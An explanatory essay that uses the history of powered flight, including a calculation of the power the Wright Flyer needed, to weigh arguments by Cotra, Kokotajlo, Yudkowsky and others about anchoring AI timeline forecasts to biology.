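# Bird flight, powered aircraft and the case for anchoring AI forecasts to biology

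## Background: biological anchors and the elements of powered flight

A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation needed for advanced AI, based on a biological quantity such as the processing a human brain does in a second, or all the processing that animal brains have done since the first neurons. Forecasters can't measure the computation advanced AI needs because nobody has built it yet, but brains exist, so some finite amount of processing must be enough for general intelligence. It is less clear that the amount a brain uses is a good guide to how much a machine will need.

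People debating whether to anchor AI forecasts to biology often cite the invention of powered flight. Birds flew for well over a hundred million years before people did, and historians know in some detail how people learned to fly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defends biological anchors by pointing to engines that caught up with bird muscle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejects them as a way to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

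### Cotra's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of more than 200 pages including appendices. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, but presented it as her own view, not the foundation's. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra has in mind roughly a tenfold rise in economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

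She splits the forecast into two questions: how much training compute a transformative model would take if developers had to build it with the algorithms of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that much. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figures are so large that only the exponent matters much. 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and an order of magnitude is one factor of ten.

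The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that an infant takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Kokotajlo calls this the human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL) milestone, the point at which developers can train a neural network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. By 2020, DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the HBHL figure, on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

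Cotra doubts that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, and her lifetime anchor is far higher. She first multiplies by about 1,000, mainly because programs learn so much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes, and neither program was close to transformative. Babies may also start out with some grasp of faces or simple physics, supplied by evolution, that a program would have to learn.

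Her other adjustment is economic. AlphaStar cost around $1 million. If ten or a hundred times as much compute were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already, so she rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and assigns less probability to values up to 10²⁷. The median of the lifetime anchor is easy to confuse with the HBHL milestone, but at about 10²⁸ FLOP it is ten thousand times larger.

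For the anchor at the far end, evolution, Cotra treats natural selection as one enormous training run and adds up the processing of all the nervous systems that took part. Neurons go back some 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. The typical animal was tiny for most of that time, so she takes a nematode worm as the average ancestor, at 10,000 FLOP per second, and supposes that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any moment. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. She says she has thought least about this estimate. She centres it on the calculated total, although she can think of ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness.

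Most of her weight goes to the neural network anchors, which lie in between. They take one thing from the brain, its rate of processing, and get the rest from experience with machine learning. Cotra supposes that engineers' designs are somewhat worse than nature's, so she allows the model 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's rate. Existing networks keep a rough proportion between processing and parameters, and from it she infers about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Bigger models need more examples to learn from. Her formula is:

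training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples that a model of that size needs; she puts α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

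Cotra works an example. Suppose that a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, must learn to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as people do. She sets H at an hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 the model needs about 65 billion examples, and the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at a price that she calls optimistic for 2020. (Her text has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her total is right for 3 billion.)

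The horizon length, H, is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but she suspects that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected people for that ability over whole generations, so trainers might need horizons of months or years to select for it too. Human feedback or chaining short reasoning steps might shorten the horizon, though. She uses three versions, with a short horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds, a medium one of up to a million seconds (about 12 days) and a long one of up to a billion. Their medians run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and most of that spread comes from H.

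The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the same rate of processing, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than finished brains. Cotra is sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. By the same reasoning, a developer could have trained the video-game learner for a few million dollars, but nobody had done so.

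| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's processing per second | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's processing per second; bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's processing per second | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
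| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's processing per second | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to be the right one, and she says they rest on intuitions that differ from person to person. They add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumes transformative AI does not arrive this century.

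Biology plays little part in the other half of the forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarized the assumptions behind it in 2022. Cotra assumes that better algorithms double the value of each operation every two to three years. She also assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Affordable compute therefore rises each year through the range in the table, and the probability of transformative AI rises with it, to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

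Ajeya Cotra announced her biological anchors report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast date was about twenty years too late.

### Lift, drag, thrust and control

An aeroplane, like a bird, is heavier than the air it displaces, so it has to keep moving to stay up. As its wings move forwards, they push air downwards, and the air pushes them up with a force called lift. The air also resists the motion with a backward force called drag, so the flyer needs a forward force, called thrust, to keep going. A bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping its wings, whereas a conventional aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from a propeller or jet. In level flight at a steady speed, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag.

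The lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) is lift divided by drag, and the higher it is, the less power level flight takes. A machine that weighs 3,000 newtons (a mass of about 300 kilograms) needs 300 newtons of thrust to stay level if its L/D is 10, and 600 if its L/D is 5. In still air, a glider with an L/D of 10 travels ten metres forward for every metre it sinks, so experimenters could learn a good deal about wings without an engine.

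An aircraft has to lift its own engine, so whether it can fly depends on the engine's weight as well as its power. The useful measure is the power-to-weight ratio, which is the power an engine or muscle delivers divided by its mass, in watts per kilogram. Muscle parity is the point at which engines reach the power-to-weight ratio of bird flight muscle. A very good engine can make up for poor wings to some extent, and excellent wings can do the same for a mediocre engine.

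Neither ratio measures control. An aircraft can pitch its nose up or down, roll to one side, or yaw left or right, and gusts can cause any of these motions. Unless the aircraft rights itself, the pilot must be able to correct each one quickly. An aircraft with plenty of power and efficient wings will still crash if nobody can steer it. Control also has no single measure that a forecaster could have plotted year by year, as one can for engines.

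On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made four flights in a powered aeroplane at Kill Devil Hills, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. Orville flew first, for 12 seconds and 120 feet (37 metres) over the ground, against a strong wind. The brothers took turns, and on the fourth flight Wilbur stayed up for 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres). Their machine was a biplane with two propellers and a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. The pilot lay on the lower wing and steered by twisting the wingtips and moving a rear rudder and a front elevator. After the fourth flight a gust turned the machine over and wrecked it. Historians usually count that morning's flights as the first controlled, sustained flights of a powered, heavier-than-air machine with a person on board. The qualifications are all needed because other people had already flown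 gliders and unpiloted powered models.

### What the comparison is supposed to settle

People cite aeroplanes in arguments about AI for three purposes, and evidence that serves one may be useless for the others.

Some want to know whether a biological quantity predicts the date of an invention. This requires a key variable, a quantity whose growth determines when the invention becomes possible. In flight, the candidate is the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and aeroplanes should appear at about the point when engines match muscle on that ratio. In AI, the candidates are model size and training time, and transformative AI should appear at about the HBHL milestone or a few orders of magnitude beyond it. This view may be wrong if something other than the key variable, such as the ability to control the machine, was holding inventors back.

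A more modest use of biology is to bound the resources that an invention needs. Cotra does this when she assigns a 90% probability that the compute of the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defends the whole method on this ground in an essay whose title states the position fairly, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The equivalent claim for flight would be that a bird shows how much power is enough to keep a given weight in the air. Somebody could accept that and still have no idea when powered flight would arrive, since a limit on power does not show when anyone will know how to use it.

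The remaining use is to test the constant-gap claim, which holds that human technology at a given date lags or leads its natural counterparts by about the same factor in different fields. Cotra relies on a loose version of this claim when she extrapolates from the brain to a machine. She cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, in which human-made devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She considers the brain's processing rate more like a device's energy use, and a lifetime of learning more like the cost of making the device. This is part of her reason for shifting the lifetime anchor by more than the factor of ten she applies to the processing rate. Aeroplanes and birds provide another pair to measure. If the gap varied wildly between pairs, Cotra's adjustments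 would be close to guesses, however well anyone had measured the brain.

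## How defenders and critics argue from flight

### Kokotajlo and the engines

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021) sets two imaginary conversations side by side, one about AI today and one about flying machines in the late 1800s. Both are between Shorty, who expects the invention soon, and Longs, who expects a long wait.

Shorty argues that human brains are giant neural networks, so developers can probably match important human skills by making giant neural networks. In the 1800s, Shorty makes the same argument about birds, which are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so a winged machine that paddles through the air ought to fly. Longs replies with a list of differences. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, while brains probably learn in some other way. A diagram of the brain's wiring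 may leave out important chemistry inside the cells. Brains can also grow neurons and reassign tissue after damage. Kokotajlo took this list from a friend who had objected to an early draft, and he wrote a matching one for birds with flapping, tiny eddies between the feathers and the regrowth of lost feathers, none of which aeroplanes turned out to need.

Shorty then names size and training time as the key variables for AI, and engine power-to-weight as the key variable for flight. The largest network of the day was about a thousandth the size of the brain, but networks were growing fast. Shorty expects developers to work out the remaining details within a few years of the HBHL milestone, and inventors to do so within a few years of muscle parity. Longs doubts that anybody knows the key variables. In the 1800s, nobody could explain how birds soar for long distances without flapping or steer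 without crashing. Evolution also needed billions of generations to produce a bird, so inventors might have to go through a long series of crashes.

Kokotajlo thinks Shorty was right about flight. His main evidence is a graph showing that engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time of the first aeroplanes. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

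The graph rests on the claim that more of the key variable makes the design problem easier. Kokotajlo argues that if engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight, more designs would work, including crude and wasteful ones, so an inventor would need less insight to find one. He doesn't mean that enlarging a bad design makes it work, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. Similarly, if a network at the HBHL milestone proves too hard to get right, developers can try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training.

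Kokotajlo's own example of a crude design contained an error. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a low centre of gravity and a small propeller for steering. A commenter pointed out that weight slung below the rotors doesn't keep such a craft upright, because the thrust tilts with the craft and nothing pushes it back. Kokotajlo admitted the error but kept the general point. However, the error concerns control, which Longs thought was missing, and extra power doesn't supply control by itself. Spare power might help indirectly, for instance by letting a craft carry a larger tail, but Kokotajlo would have to show that separately.

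### When a missing feature counts

The other half of Kokotajlo's case, which doesn't depend on engines, responds to the common claim that transformative AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argues that brains would look just as they do now even if transformative AI required only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long.

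A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder. Ten times the learning would mean a far longer childhood, with more exposure to predators. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so refining the brain takes almost no extra resources. Much of the brain's intricacy may also make animals want what helps them reproduce, without adding to their abilities. Evolution is therefore about equally likely to produce an intricate, efficient brain whether or not a crude design would also work, so the brain's intricacy is little evidence of how hard AI is to build.

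Kokotajlo argues from this that a feature that brains have and AI lacks counts against near-term AI only if transformative AI needs it and developers will be slow to find it once they can build large enough models and train them for long enough. Aeroplanes never needed to flap, match birds in energy efficiency or take off from rough ground. They did need control, but inventors found it. He expects AI developers to find what they need fairly quickly too, because they can search more efficiently than evolution did, make the search easier with more compute, and borrow ideas from biology.

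One commenter noted that this argument doesn't address how often each ability evolved. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-like intelligence evolved once. That suggests intelligence is harder for a blind search to find, and anyone who reasons from aeroplanes to AI may underestimate the difficulty.

Kokotajlo applies the test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He rejects the argument that transformative AI must be distant because people learn from far less data than AI does and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled. He answers that a bird as wasteful of energy as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work fine.

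He then builds a better argument, partly from Cotra's work, that AI would need to learn from little data to transform the world, and that this ability may take a long time to develop. Jobs with plentiful data, such as driving trucks or answering calls, wouldn't transform the world if AI did them. Running companies, leading armies and designing chips might, but a slow learner in those jobs would make many expensive mistakes, and the world would have changed by the time it had learned. Researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn from less data. Larger networks need less, but they might still need more than people do after growing by a few more orders of magnitude. A search for better designs might take as much computation as evolution did. There is also no obvious reason why efficient learning should require a network the size of a brain, so the failure to achieve it in small networks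 is evidence that large ones may fail too.

Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up factual claims that would persuade him if true, but he hadn't checked them and thinks some are false. He also suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from the energy efficiency of birds or the difficulty of control. He thinks efficiency turned out to be less necessary, and control less difficult, than those arguments would have needed. Judging how difficult control was, however, depends on how much work the Wrights and others had to do to solve it and whether better engines would have spared them that work, which the engine graph doesn't show.

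He called flight only "weak evidence" that transformative AI will arrive around the HBHL milestone, and he wanted a study of other inventions that have a natural counterpart. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence for an early date. A commenter offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The Sun shows that sustained fusion is possible, and someone reasoning like Shorty could treat temperature and pressure as the key variables and control of the hot gas as a detail. But physicists have worked on controlling the gas for decades and still have not built a fusion power station.

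### Yudkowsky's three factors and twenty watts

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written late in 2021, is also a dialogue, in which he argues with imaginary versions of real forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can do. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss engines, and he mentions flight mainly as something that people foresaw in general but whose timing they failed to predict.

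His earliest opponent is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would match it around 2010, which they did in 2008. In the dialogue, Moravec expects human-level AI to arrive at about the same time, which it did not. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this misreads the book. Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that power before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer not until 2030, and Christiano read him as expecting the large effects between those dates. If Christiano is right, Moravec is a much weaker example of failure than he appears in the dialogue.

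The objection itself doesn't need Moravec to have been wrong. Yudkowsky holds that the date of AGI depends on three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. In symbols, let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

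C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The computing power available (C) rises over time, and the computing power needed to build AGI (R) falls as people's knowledge (K) grows, so the two should eventually meet. But only C has been graphed. Nobody can measure K well, and almost nobody knows anything about R. The brain only indicates how much computing power evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's, and that figure isn't R for any human level of knowledge. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if somebody proved this law, it wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows the current minimum.

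Flight fits the same scheme. C is the power-to-weight ratio of the best engines, K is what people know about wings and control, and R is the ratio an aeroplane needs given K. Shorty uses the ratio of bird muscle as a stand-in for R.

Cotra tries to allow for K by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks such a smooth rate fits the past badly. By his reckoning, it implies that developers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the compute, and could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Cotra answered that her definition gives a large team of good researchers a few years and a practically unlimited budget. She thinks such a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more compute. They therefore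 disagree partly about whether a year's algorithms include only the techniques already in print or also what good researchers could add with a few years and enough money.

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that brains and machines consume resources differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should too, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. If comparing resources were a sound method, he argues, it should work for watts as well as for operations. In his view, people see that comparing watts is absurd only because they know how differently bodies and chips use energy. They miss the same absurdity in comparing operations because they don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will use it.

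He does name some differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do anything quick in about a hundred successive steps, with enormous numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine can't generally imitate a fast serial one, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip very little. He also estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics permits. He is confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, and equally confident that this gives no indication of when anyone will build one.

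The figure for the brain's efficiency is also disputed. Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view in *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that if brains are highly efficient, AGI would have to resemble them and would use compute and data in predictable, brain-like ways. Biological anchors would then be much more reliable. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to him and argues the claim in its title. The energy figure may matter less than either side supposes because, as another commenter told Cannell, a brain could use very little energy on each operation and still perform far more operations than its task requires.

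### Whether engine power escapes the objection

A bird's power output is a poor anchor for forecasting aeroplanes, just as the brain's 20 watts is for forecasting AI. James Watt's steam engines of the 1780s delivered far more power than any bird but were far too heavy to fly. A forecaster who expected aeroplanes once engines matched birds in power would have been more than a century early.

The power-to-weight ratio is a better choice because there is a physical reason to use it. A flyer has to carry its own engine, and any two flyers with the same weight, speed and L/D need the same power, whatever supplies it. Muscles and engines consume fuel very differently, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the ratio measures the mechanical power they deliver, which already reflects those differences. A watt from a pigeon's breast muscle does the same work on the air as a watt from a petrol engine, apart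 from losses in the wings or propeller.

Training compute, by contrast, measures what goes into learning, and the ability gained per operation depends on the algorithm. Wing design similarly affects how much thrust an aircraft needs, but within narrow limits. Doubling the lift-to-drag ratio only halves the thrust required, whereas the medians of Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³.

Yudkowsky's complaint about consumption applies much less to engines than to FLOP. That helps Shorty's account of flight, but it also weakens the inference from flight to AI, because mechanics explains why the engine ratio matters, while no comparable theory explains how much training compute a mind needs. The complaint about timing still applies to both, since even with an engine that matches muscle, people can't make an aeroplane until they know how to build and steer the rest of it.

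### Replies to Yudkowsky

Karnofsky replied to the argument about 20 watts that he would take an interest in a forecast based on power use if, among other things, machines' power use were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to roughly match the brain's efficiency with computation than with energy, and good reason to think they can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. This is a sensible reason to prefer operations to watts, although it rests on experience with AI, which is less firm a basis than the mechanics of flight.

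Karnofsky treats anchors as bounds because he thinks that if a developer could afford an extremely wasteful method, and had decades to improve on it, AI should probably have arrived by then. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a bound assumes the wasteful method would work at all. In 2021 he suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from that design would probably be enough.

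The imaginary Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue also objects that he can't say both that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high and that it gives no upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair. He replies that forecasters can learn very little about the date from biological estimates, and that he separately thinks Cotra's date is too late because of his own view of AI. He suggests that people who insist on anchors use two at once, the computation of all evolution and that of a single brain. As knowledge grows, the computation needed for AGI should fall from the first figure towards the second. He doubts that anyone can get a date from this either.

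Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on a draft of Kokotajlo's essay, defended the attention to hardware. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. He argued that, on plausible accounts, hardware explains more of the progress, partly because new software is often written to exploit new hardware. In his view, a forecast should also include labour and time, but compute deserves the most effort.

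He cited experiments that Christiano had commissioned on old and new chess programs. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that event on about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing budget; with modern hardware, on much less than a thousandth. This makes hardware look several times more important. Software looks more important if the target is a program of 2015, because the old software could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend that range. If he is right, compute can be the main source of progress over a long period even though each advance depends on somebody having found an algorithm that can use it. The same reasoning applies to Leonardo's machine with a huge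 engine.

Kokotajlo gives the brain-sized anchors less weight than Cotra does, but he thinks her framework can accommodate Yudkowsky's objection, since a user can discard all six anchors and enter any distribution over training compute. This answers the objection by removing the biology from the framework, which remains a useful way to organize a guess about R.

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that suitable training data might run short before compute does, an objection Karnofsky found more compelling than Yudkowsky's main points. In this view, language models were a fortunate case because people had already written enormous amounts of text for them to predict, and nobody knew what data would teach a machine everything else. If data is the obstacle, it resembles control in flight, because the finished machine needs it and no graph of the key variable includes it.

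### Imitation, versatility and balloons

AI researchers used flight to make a different point long before this debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook first published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute the success of artificial flight to people who stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. They add that nobody in aeronautics aims to build a machine so like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes drew a similar lesson in *On Computational Wings* (1998). They criticized the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. They thought AI should look for general principles of intelligence, as aerodynamics supplies general principles of flight.

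The textbook lesson is about how to build a machine, so a forecaster can accept it and still use biological anchors. Cotra takes a quantity from the brain without proposing to copy it. But the lesson gives some support to Yudkowsky, because the less a machine's design borrows from its natural counterpart, the less reason there is to expect both to need similar resources. Readers would need to consult the Wrights' papers to judge how far the brothers really stopped learning from birds.

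A 2022 parody uses the comparison to mock people who belittle AI. Its narrator is unimpressed by aeroplanes because none has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff like an eagle, pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick, or held steady in a violent wind like a hummingbird. The narrator concludes that planes are narrow machines and that most bird jobs are safe for decades. The parody works because aircraft changed war and travel without doing any of these things. An AI could similarly transform an economy while remaining worse than people at many tasks. Kokotajlo makes a related point when he says that powerful research tools would be enough.

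The joke does contain a serious objection, however. Inventors of aircraft wanted to carry people through the air, so they could ignore most of what birds do. If transformative AI has to cope with the full variety of human work, the success of a specialised machine is a poor precedent. The example of aeroplanes can't show how much versatility is necessary, which is the same question that Kokotajlo asks about data efficiency.

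Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that a builder needs a concept of aerodynamic lift. Critics of the essay have since pointed to the Montgolfier brothers, who sent people up in a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke raised it. The balloon actually rose because hot air is lighter than the cold air around it. The brothers had watched fabric rise over a fire, and they could build, test and try again without the right theory. People who expect AI to come from experiment before theory can fairly cite them as a precedent.

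Balloons are also a problem for Shorty's argument. They carried people 120 years before the Wrights, without an engine, so a forecaster who had waited for muscle parity would have missed the first human flights. Muscle parity is a candidate for the key variable only once someone has specified heavier-than-air flight, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that the invention will take the form the natural example suggests. But balloons drift with the wind, so their passengers still needed a light engine to travel where they chose.

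## Calculation: how much power a flying machine needs

Unlike a balloon, an aeroplane needs an engine to stay up, and a short calculation gives the power it requires.

The thrust that a machine needs in steady level flight is its weight divided by L/D. Its weight is m·g, where m is the mass of the loaded machine in kilograms and g is the strength of gravity, 9.81 newtons per kilogram. Power is force times speed, so moving the machine at an airspeed of v metres per second takes m·g·v/(L/D) watts. Propellers waste part of the engine's output in churning the air, so the engine has to supply more than this. If η is the propeller's efficiency, meaning the fraction of the engine's power that it turns into useful work, the engine must deliver

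P = m·g·v / ((L/D)·η)

The speed in this formula is speed through the air. The Wrights' longest flight of 17 December 1903 averaged only about 10 miles per hour over the ground, but because they were flying into a headwind, their airspeed was about 30 miles per hour.

### The 1903 Flyer

The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* gives a loaded weight of 750 pounds (340 kilograms), and the Pima Air & Space Museum gives a top speed of 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). For the propellers, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Before the First Powered Flight* gives an efficiency of 66% and a combined thrust of 90 pounds (400 newtons), just enough for the machine to take off and fly. If 90 pounds was also the drag, L/D was 750 divided by 90, or 8.3. Then

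P = 340 × 9.81 × 13.4 / (8.3 × 0.66) ≈ 8,150 watts

or 10.9 horsepower, at 746 watts to the horsepower. The engine gave 16 horsepower when it started and 12.5 once it was running, and museums usually quote 12. So the Flyer had 10 to 15% more power than it needed.

The drag is the least certain of these inputs. The University of Houston gives a thrust of 67 pounds for each of the two propellers at 30 miles per hour. If the propellers were 66% efficient, producing that thrust would take about 16 horsepower, which the engine gave only at the start. Kevin Kochersberger, in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, puts the L/D of the brothers' 1902 glider at 7. If the Flyer had done no better, it would have needed 13 horsepower, slightly more than it had. However, Kochersberger, who helped to test a full-size reproduction and flew it in 2003, found that the Flyer gained considerable lift from flying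 close to the ground, which obstructs the air that the wings push down. The propellers may also have been more than 66% efficient. Tests of reproductions a century later gave about 75%, which would reduce the power needed to 9.6 horsepower. The calculation is probably right to within a fifth or so, and on any of these estimates the Flyer had little power to spare.

### Trading engine power against design

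In the formula, for a given weight and speed, the designer's skill affects the power needed only through the product of L/D and η. Halving that product doubles the power needed, and an engine that is twice as powerful but no heavier makes up for it exactly.

The Wrights' 1901 glider is an example of a worse wing. Paul Dees's *How Gliders Helped the Wright Brothers Invent the Airplane* estimates its best L/D at 4.6, and a wind-tunnel test of a full-size replica gave 3.9. For worse propellers, the Commission gives efficiencies of 40 to 50% for nineteenth-century European designs and 52% for those of Samuel Langley, the Wrights' American rival. The table keeps the Flyer's weight and speed but changes the L/D and propeller efficiency. Its last column shows the power-to-weight ratio that an engine as heavy as the Wrights', about 91 kilograms, would have needed. Their engine produced about 100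 watts per kilogram.

| Wing and propeller | L/D | η | Power needed (hp) | Engine ratio needed (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer, with a good modern wooden propeller | 8.3 | 85% | 8.5 | 70 |
| Flyer as it flew | 8.3 | 66% | 10.9 | 90 |
| Flyer, with Langley's propeller | 8.3 | 52% | 13.8 | 110 |
| 1901 glider's wing, Wright propeller | 4.6 | 66% | 19.8 | 160 |
| 1901 glider's wing, European propeller | 4.6 | 45% | 29 | 240 |

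(The modern figure comes from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Coffyn's Flying Machine*, which puts a Wright propeller of 1911 at 81%, four points below today's best wooden ones.)

The wings improved somewhat less than the table suggests, because Dees's 4.6 is for flight well above the ground. The Wrights recorded up to 7 with the 1901 glider when it was skimming the sand, although its speed varied a lot during those measurements.

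Robert Ash, who managed the wind-tunnel tests of the reproductions, said in a U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission release (2003) that the December flight "was not possible without the Wright propeller designs". The 13.8 horsepower in the third row supports his claim, because it is more than the running engine could produce. But it is only about a tenth more, so a slightly better engine would have worked as well as the better propeller. By 1908 the Wrights were selling aeroplanes with engines of about 35 horsepower. Such an engine could have kept even the machine in the bottom row in the air if it had weighed no more than the 1903 engine.

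This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that more engine power lets cruder designs work. Across the range of wings and propellers in use around 1900, an engine two or three times as powerful could substitute for the best aerodynamic work of the time.

Extra weight costs more than the formula suggests at first sight, because a heavier machine must also fly faster. The lift of a wing is

L = ½·ρ·v²·S·C

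where ρ is the density of the air, S is the wing's area and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. With the same wing at the same angle, lift can rise only if speed does, so v grows as the square root of m. Power depends on m times v and therefore grows as m to the power 1.5. Ten extra pounds on the Flyer would have raised the power it needed by 2%. This is a small amount, but Kochersberger plotted separate power curves for 750 and 760 pounds.

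### What spare power does for control

The formula balances forces but leaves out rotation, which a pilot has to control. In *The Wright Brothers*, the engineer Fred Culick (2003) argues that light engines had "practically solved" the problem of power by the end of the nineteenth century. Inventors also understood how lift balances weight and thrust balances drag, but they had no account of turning forces. Culick finds that nobody trying to build an aeroplane, including the Wrights, wrote down the equations for them. He calculates that if the Flyer's nose rose or dipped and the pilot did nothing, the error doubled in about 0.6 seconds, not much longer than a person's reaction time. A slower instability, in which the machine slid into a tightening turn, doubled in about two seconds. Student test pilots who flew a simulation found the combination especially hard, because a pilot who concentrated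 on the nose could lose control of the turn.

A stronger engine would not have fixed either fault, and it would probably have left the pilot less time to react because the machine would have flown faster. According to Dees, Langley, Clément Ader and Hiram Maxim failed because they tried to fly under power before they had dealt with control.

Spare power could have helped indirectly, though, by letting the Flyer carry ballast. The Flyer was unstable in pitch because its centre of gravity lay too far back. Culick estimates that ballast in the nose equal to nearly 40% of the machine's weight would have moved the centre of gravity to the front edge of the wing, about where the instability disappears. By the 1.5-power rule, a machine 40% heavier needs 1.66 times the power, or about 18 horsepower. An engine 50% more powerful than the Wrights' could have carried that load.

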